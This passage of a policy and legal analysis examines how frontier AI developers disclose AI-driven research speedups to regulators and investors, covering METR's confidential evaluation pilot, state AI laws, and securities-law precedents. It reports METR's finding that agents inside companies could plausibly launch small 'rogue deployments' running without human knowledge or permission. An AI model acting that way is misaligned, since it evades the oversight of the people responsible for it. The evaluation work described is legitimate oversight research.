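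The Governor of California announced recommendations on November 18 that include transparency into automated AI R&D, wider incident reporting and mandatory independent oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations, which are not law, would also give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. A developer would then report its speed to the same government that could restrict it, so a fast developer would have a strong reason to report a low figure even if confidentiality were perfect. The transparency proposal therefore depends on independent verification of what developers report.

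### Outside evaluators and the silent exit

Developers can also give confidential evidence to an outside evaluator, which then publishes its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside the four companies between February 16 and March 16. The process had four steps:

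1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and about trends in its pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Until it had approved any, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public.
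4. METR wrote a joint public report and sent the companies a draft one week before publication. They could comment on the draft but not veto it.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not make these deployments highly robust. All four named companies let METR publish this unflattering result.

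But a company could read its private report before deciding whether to leave, so the published results could leave out some of the worst ones. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, five get good results and five get bad ones, and three of the five with bad results leave. The public report then covers seven companies, and two of them (29%) have bad results, compared with 50% of the companies METR examined. The report would make the industry look safer than it is, even if every published finding were accurate.

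Readers cannot correct for this because they don't know how many companies left. They also can't treat a company's absence as bad news, since the company may have withdrawn, declined to take part or never been invited. A company with bad results can therefore leave silently and hide among companies that METR never examined, just as a developer with a low figure in the unraveling example could hide among developers that had never measured their speedup.

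The option to leave silently can also affect the findings about companies that stay, because an evaluator that wants to keep a participant may soften its wording. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced both its offer of a silent exit and which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It had evidence about the pace of progress at four leading developers, but it tried not to invite comparisons between them and so did not set out to show which was fastest.

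Naming the participants at the start would solve the selection problem, because readers would notice if a company dropped out. But fewer companies might agree to join on those terms, and METR had no legal power to make them. A legal duty to take part would remove the option to leave. METR presented the pilot as a step toward a better process, "not designed to provide robust accountability", and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

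### Different messages for investors and regulators

A confidential channel is most useful when a developer would be honest with regulators if rivals couldn't hear. Suppose a developer gains 5 when regulators believe the truth about its speedup, perhaps because it wants rules that suit its actual pace. If its speedup is high, it could also gain 8 by convincing rivals that it is low. A fast developer would then lie in public, so regulators could believe its statement only if it were made in private.

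The same channel does harm when having a second audience keeps the developer honest. In the earlier mutual-discipline example, a public claim was credible because the regulators' likely reaction kept a slow developer from exaggerating to investors. Once developers can speak to regulators separately, both fast and slow ones can report a high speedup to investors and a low one to regulators, so neither audience learns which developers are fast.

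This happens only with statements that regulators cannot check. A regulator that can examine a developer's benchmark data and internal forecasts doesn't need investors to keep the developer honest. A regulator that receives only a short summary, without the underlying assessment, has little way to check what it is told.

Comparing what a developer tells investors with what it tells regulators can restore the discipline. Suppose a developer caught giving different answers loses whatever it hoped to gain, plus 20 in penalties and lost trust. With the payoffs from the mutual-discipline example, a fast developer saves 6 by telling regulators "low" if nobody notices, so the risk is worth taking only if the chance of a comparison is below 23%. A slow developer gains 10 by telling investors "high", so for it the threshold is 33%. Comparing slightly more than a third of the reports would deter both.

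Comparing what a developer tells each audience reveals only contradictions, so it would miss a lie told to both. But a developer that tells both the same thing is in the same position as one making a single public statement, and in this example such a developer does better by telling the truth.

The loss of 20 is the weak point, because state fines alone would deter almost nobody from exaggerating to investors. Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation under SB 53 and at $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Anthropic gained hundreds of times as much from each 1% on its offering price. Most of the loss would have to come from lost trust or from securities law.

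No public evidence shows that a developer has given investors a high speedup figure and regulators a low one. The best-documented case of a developer giving different readers different versions is Anthropic's August risk report, and in that case METR, the private reader, got the higher figure. Nobody outside the Office of Emergency Services can say how the summaries sent to California compare.

### Comparing messages and noting redactions

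State officials who have a developer's confidential summary can compare it with the developer's prospectus without any new legal power, because the prospectus is public. The SEC can make the same comparison only if a state sends it the summary. New York may do that, but California's law gives its officials no clear authority to do so.

Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could start easily because its AI office belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services. A shared platform would help states notice if a developer gave them different accounts, but it would not by itself include the SEC or the EU's AI Office.

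Even officials who have all the documents may not be able to tell whether the documents conflict, because the overall pace can double while AI alone accounts for a smaller speedup. Regulators would need to specify the quantity being measured, the baseline period and the date before a comparison could show much. New York's office could set this definition through its rulemaking power, and other states could then adopt it.

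Another remedy is to publish a headline figure and share only the supporting evidence in confidence. All audiences then act on the same number, while rivals learn little about the method. The figure has to be specific, because a headline of "less than 2" fit this arrangement in August and still left public readers with a much lower estimate than METR's. A central estimate with a range would be better. It would also help to give the evaluator the right to correct the headline in public.

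METR's review of the February risk report shows why that right matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. It changed its view because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations. An evaluator allowed only to endorse or reject the report's conclusion could not have disclosed that the case for it was inadequate.

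If developers had to note their redactions, readers would know that something was missing. Both state laws already require a developer that redacts a published safety document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. The developer must also keep the unredacted version for five years. METR used a looser standard in its pilot, noting a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without a note.

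A note that material was removed does not tell readers which way to adjust their estimates. A developer that fears both rivals and regulators might remove evidence that its research is faster than people think, or evidence that one of its methods failed. An evaluator could make the note more useful by adding whether the missing material suggests the headline figure is too high or too low. This would not reveal any method, but for a speedup figure, the direction alone gives rivals new information.

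### Leaks, records requests and staff

Sharing a report with more agencies makes contradictions easier to catch but leaks more likely. In the first example, the developer preferred to confide in its regulator as long as the chance of a leak was below 60%. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of passing the information to a rival, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 readers and 63% with 100. A report that circulates among many states could therefore make developers as reluctant to disclose as a public report would. Sharing only the headline figure and keeping the evidence in one office would reduce this problem.

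Officials who change jobs can also take information with them, and AI developers want to hire people who understand these reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, had one writer who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another who now works at Anthropic. One of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that any of them has disclosed anything, but the same few hundred people may end up writing these reports, reading them and working for rivals of the developers that file them.

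Public-records requests are a smaller risk within California and New York, because both laws exempt the reports outright. But the exemptions may not protect a report shared with another state or a federal agency, which would apply its own records law. A rival could request the report there, and the outcome would depend on how well that law protects trade secrets.

A lack of qualified staff is probably the biggest problem. New York's AI office hired its first full-time employee in September, a little over three months before it was due to start enforcing the RAISE Act (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Money may not be the main obstacle, because the act charges large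 developers for the office's costs.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 weeks of work in all, which suggests how many people a serious check would need. Repeating it every quarter for five developers would take 550 weeks of work a year, or about 12 full-time specialists. A state could hire that many, but it would be competing with companies whose employees own shares worth millions.

California plans to rely partly on outside reviewers under two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. IFP, a think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to develop the technical capacity to verify claims about automated AI R&D. Until states have such help, they can at least require developers to keep the evidence behind each confidential figure so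 that an auditor could check it later.

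## Legal exposure when investors and regulators are told different things

A developer that gives investors one speedup figure and regulators another may not break any rule with either statement alone. But the two together add legal risk, because each can be used as evidence that the company knew the other was misleading.

Suppose a developer tells investors in a pitch that AI has made its research "three times as fast", but puts the acceleration at 1.8 times in a safety report the same month. Its own policy requires extra safety measures starting at 2 times. The finance team used researchers' productivity uplift, about 2.8 times, while the safety team estimated the pace of R&D. Neither document explains the difference.

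If progress disappoints and the share price falls, investors can cite the safety report to argue that executives knew research wasn't three times as fast. If a model causes serious harm instead, a state attorney general can cite the investor pitch to argue that the company knew it had passed its own threshold. The developer has an honest explanation, but will be giving it for the first time in court. Its position is worse if the same executive approved both documents.

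### What a claimant must prove

| Rule | Who can sue | What they must prove | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Buyers of shares sold through a prospectus | A material false statement, or a material omission that misleads or that breaks a disclosure requirement | None, for the company |
| Rule 10b-5 | Buyers and sellers of any security; the SEC | A material false or misleading statement; investors must also prove reliance and a loss it caused | Intent or deliberate recklessness |
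| Section 17(a)(2) | The SEC | That the seller obtained money through a material false or misleading statement | Negligence |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's safety framework | Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is the strictest of these rules. A company is liable for a material error in its prospectus even if everyone involved believed the statement, and most buyers don't have to show that they read it. Damages can equal the fall in value below the offering price. On a billion shares, roughly the number Anthropic sold, a fall to $10 below that price would mean damages of up to $10 billion. The company can reduce this amount by proving that something else caused the fall.

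Under Section 11, courts judge a prospectus as it stood on the day the SEC declared the filing effective, which for Anthropic was November 18. Wording that Anthropic had replaced by then doesn't count. Buyers who sue must also trace their shares to the offering. That could be hard for people who bought on the open market, because employees could sell some of their shares from the first day.

Rule 10b-5 applies much more widely, including to interviews and sales of private shares. An exaggerated speedup mainly hurts people who buy shares, while an understated one hurts those who sell, such as employees who cash out before good news. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) defines deliberate recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a known or obvious danger of misleading investors.

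Investors would struggle to prove that a false speedup claim caused their loss, because a correction might come out on the same day as an earnings report or a fall in chip stocks.

Under a 1995 law, investors who sue must also describe specific facts that make intent to deceive at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, usually before they can demand internal documents. Conflicting public statements are useful at this stage because investors can find them without the company's help.

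### Silence and half-truths

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) that investors generally can't use Rule 10b-5 to sue over silence alone. Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored high-sulfur fuel oil, had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. Its shares fell 41% after it announced a drop in contracted storage. The investors argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the limit as a known trend.

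The Court ruled unanimously that breaking a disclosure requirement isn't enough for a private claim under the part of the rule that covers false statements. Investors must identify something the company said that the omission made misleading. The Court called these statements half-truths, meaning they are accurate as far as they go but leave out critical qualifications. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements itself, and Section 11 does create liability for leaving required information out of a prospectus.

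A developer that has never discussed its speed is therefore fairly safe from investors' suits under Rule 10b-5. A developer is less safe if it announces "AI has tripled our coding output" without saying that its overall research pace has hardly changed, especially if it presents the coding figure as evidence of faster progress.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A risk warning in a company's filings can mislead investors if the event it warns about has already occurred. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data to outside developers for three years. According to the investors' complaint, staff warned in a memo that disclosure would trigger "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai would have to testify before Congress. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors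 had not changed materially. After the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw, Alphabet's shares fell by about $76 over three days.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the claims about the quarterly reports proceed. It held that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. It also treated Alphabet's alleged wish to avoid regulators as evidence that the company meant to hide the problem from investors. An executive who wrote "keep the speedup below 2 or we'll get hearings" would create similar evidence. The court decided only that the allegations were strong enough to go forward, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

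Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business. The company allegedly knew by then that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused user data. The Ninth Circuit majority in *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how much harm would follow. A dissenting judge objected that Facebook had never claimed to be free of significant breaches.

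In *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), Facebook told the U.S. Supreme Court that other courts are more lenient. It said the Sixth Circuit doesn't require companies to disclose that a risk has materialized, and that six other circuits require disclosure only if the company knows the event will harm its business. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal without deciding the question, so the stricter rule still applies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

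In the ongoing *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), a judge in the Northern District of California rejected Facebook's argument that it made no sense to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that such filings exist to inform the market. The surviving claims also cover Mark Zuckerberg's assurances to Congress that users controlled their data. Investors can therefore sue over what an executive tells legislators in public, and a developer can't assume that its testimony on AI risk is legally separate from what it tells shareholders.

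A developer would be in a similar position if it warned that it "may" reach a safety threshold after its leaders had concluded that it already had. Admitting that the event has already happened helps. The Ninth Circuit contrasted Alphabet with Tesla, which had acknowledged already having the kind of production problems it warned about. Anthropic's amended risk factor gives it similar protection by admitting that the company once recognized an acceleration late.

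Companies can also try to protect themselves with a general disclaimer. After the Alphabet decision, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider stating that a listed risk may already have materialized. If every developer added that sentence, readers could not tell from it which of them had passed a threshold. The disclaimer might not protect companies either, since the Ninth Circuit gave Facebook little credit for its broad warnings.

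### California's rule on statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the ban also covers what a company says about implementing and complying with its own safety framework.

A speedup figure alone is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. The rule on compliance with a developer's own framework could cover more speedup claims. Suppose a framework requires new measures once AI doubles the developer's rate of progress. If the developer reports a speedup of 1.8 times but believes it is 2.3, it may mislead the public about whether those measures are due. A developer with no such threshold could publish the same false figure with less legal risk, so the rule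 gives companies some reason to keep numerical thresholds out of their frameworks.

Fines under the law depend on the severity of the violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, the California State Assembly analysis shows. A finding that a safety report was misleading could cost a developer much more than the fine, because investors could use it as evidence for a securities claim.

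PYMNTS's *California Attorney General Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without safeguards. The allegation concerns how OpenAI handled its models, not how fast it said its research was going.

### Enforcement over exaggerated AI claims

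US authorities have brought several cases over "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes four of the six cases in the table. According to the State of AI website, the Presto Automation case was the first against a listed company. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) is the most recent.

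| Company and year | Claim | Truth, according to the authorities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | AI predicts which companies are "about to make it big" | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Censure and a $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | "First regulated AI financial advisor" with expert AI forecasts | It lacked the AI capabilities it advertised | Censure and a $175,000 penalty |
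| Kubient, 2024 | Its software stopped about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products | The company had analyzed no actual data | Former chief executive pleaded guilty; a year and a day in prison |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its voice AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to step in on most orders | Settlement without a fine |
| Nate, 2025 | AI completed online purchases, with a success rate of 93% to 97% | Automation was "effectively zero"; call-center workers placed the orders | Founder pleaded not guilty; civil and criminal cases pending in June 2026 |
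| GenesisAI, 2026 | Revenue of up to $250 million by 2024; up to 25 partnerships | The forecasts had no reasonable basis and the partnerships were unenforceable | Settled; founder to pay a $50,000 penalty and about $59,000 in repayment and interest |

All six cases concern products, services or business prospects, and none concerns a claim about how fast a company's own research goes. One reason may be that product claims are easier to disprove. Investigators can count how many of Nate's orders went through without human help. If a developer claimed a research speedup of 2.5, investigators would have to show that the figure was false even though METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

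Kubient is probably the closest precedent for a false speedup figure in a prospectus, because it put a specific performance number in its public offering documents. GenesisAI is more relevant to forecasts. The SEC accused the company and its founder only of negligence, so a developer could face charges over a baseless prediction even if its leaders believed it.

The Nate case shows that private companies are not exempt. The company's founder allegedly misled seed and Series A investors, who buy shares in a company's early funding rounds (Nisli, 2026), and raised more than $40 million. According to Quinn Emanuel, this is the first case of its kind to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The SEC's earlier AI settlements involved no admission of wrongdoing, so they offer little guidance on how courts would distinguish optimism from fraud.

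The AI cases have involved small fines against small companies. By contrast, the truck maker Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million over claims about its technology, including a video of a prototype that appeared to drive but was rolling downhill. State authorities can also act on misleading performance figures. State of AI reports that Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over allegations that its accuracy claims had misled hospitals. Pieces paid no fine but accepted five years of monitoring and disclosure requirements. Companies can choose how to measure accuracy, as they can with speedups.

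### The main defenses

The developer in the opening example can argue that both of its figures are correct because they measure different things. That argument is strongest if the developer named the quantity and the baseline in each document. But courts ask how a reasonable investor would understand the claim, and few investors would take "research is three times as fast" to mean that each researcher gets more done while overall progress is only 1.8 times as fast.

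A company that gave investors and regulators different estimates on different dates can argue that it didn't have the later information when it made the earlier statement. It needs dated records of its estimates to prove this, but the same records could show that it knew earlier than it admitted. The defense is weaker if the company repeats an old figure without checking it.

Investors can't sue over a sincere opinion just because it turns out to be wrong. An appeals court decision quoted by the case-law site FlawFinder treated Meta's use of "manageable" as opinion because "we think" came before it. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undercut its basis. For example, a company that says "We believe our speedup is below 2" would be taking a risk if most of its own measurements were above 2.

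Courts assume that investors discount general optimism. The Ninth Circuit dismissed claims over Pichai's description of a "very robust and strong privacy program" and over similar assurances in a letter to a senator, because those statements described no concrete facts. "AI is transforming our research" would probably be safe for the same reason, but the more specific "AI has doubled our rate of progress" probably would not.

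Federal law protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with specific, meaningful warnings. It protected Twitter, which had told investors that it was improving an advertising product over several quarters and was "not there yet", but had not disclosed the effects of a software bug. The law doesn't protect forecasts made in initial public offerings or by companies that don't yet file regular reports with the SEC, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's November 10 statement about what it expected from future models. Courts may still excuse a forecast in a prospectus if it comes with specific warnings.

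A company that publishes a fact in one place is less likely to have intended to hide it in another. In a 2025 decision that the Northern District of California discusses, an appeals court doubted that a company meant to defraud investors by concealing information it was disclosing in many other settings. Facebook could not use this argument because journalists had revealed most of what was public about Cambridge Analytica.

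A public safety report can help a developer that gives investors less detail, but a confidential submission to a regulator can't, because investors never see it. The submission is still evidence of what the company knew, and California's public-records exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

Anthropic's statements look fairly safe by these standards. The August report is the weakest point because it left out the qualification, but Anthropic's openness with METR would make an intent to deceive hard to prove. Anthropic could argue that the November system card and prospectus used different definitions, and both were public more than a week before investors bought shares in the offering.

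### One figure, vague wording or silence

The table compares a developer's options, using illustrative numbers. A successful legal claim costs it 60 in damages and lost trust.

| What the developer tells its audiences | Benefit | Chance of a successful claim | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high figure to investors, a low one to regulators | 12 | 20% | 0 |
| The same precise figure to everyone | 10 | 5% | 7 |
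| The same vague statement to everyone | 4 | 1% | 3.4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The law clearly discourages giving investors and regulators conflicting figures, but it does less to make developers precise. In this example, a precise figure is the best choice only while the chance of a successful legal claim stays below 11%. A developer that can't measure its speedup well may judge the risk to be higher and say only that AI is making its research "significantly faster". Since speedup is hard to measure, I think the law mostly pushes developers toward vague wording that stays the same for every audience.

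An outside evaluation can change that choice. A developer that publishes METR's estimate, with its range and baseline, has a reasonable basis for the figure and good evidence that it believed what it said. Quoting only the top of the range would be riskier.

Companies have an incentive to stay silent about their speed in interviews and blog posts, where they usually have no duty to mention it. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens this effect, but a cautious lawyer might still advise saying less.

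Companies can leave less out of a prospectus. SEC rules require them to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, and Section 11 makes them liable for material omissions of required information. A company can argue either way about whether faster research counts as such a trend, because the answer depends on how directly it affects sales and costs.

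Once a company has spoken about a subject, it is also harder for it to stay silent about later developments. Anthropic has told investors that it met its safety threshold because of what it expected from future models. If it repeats that statement in its annual report after those models have fallen short, or have sped up its research far more than it expected, investors could call the statement a half-truth.
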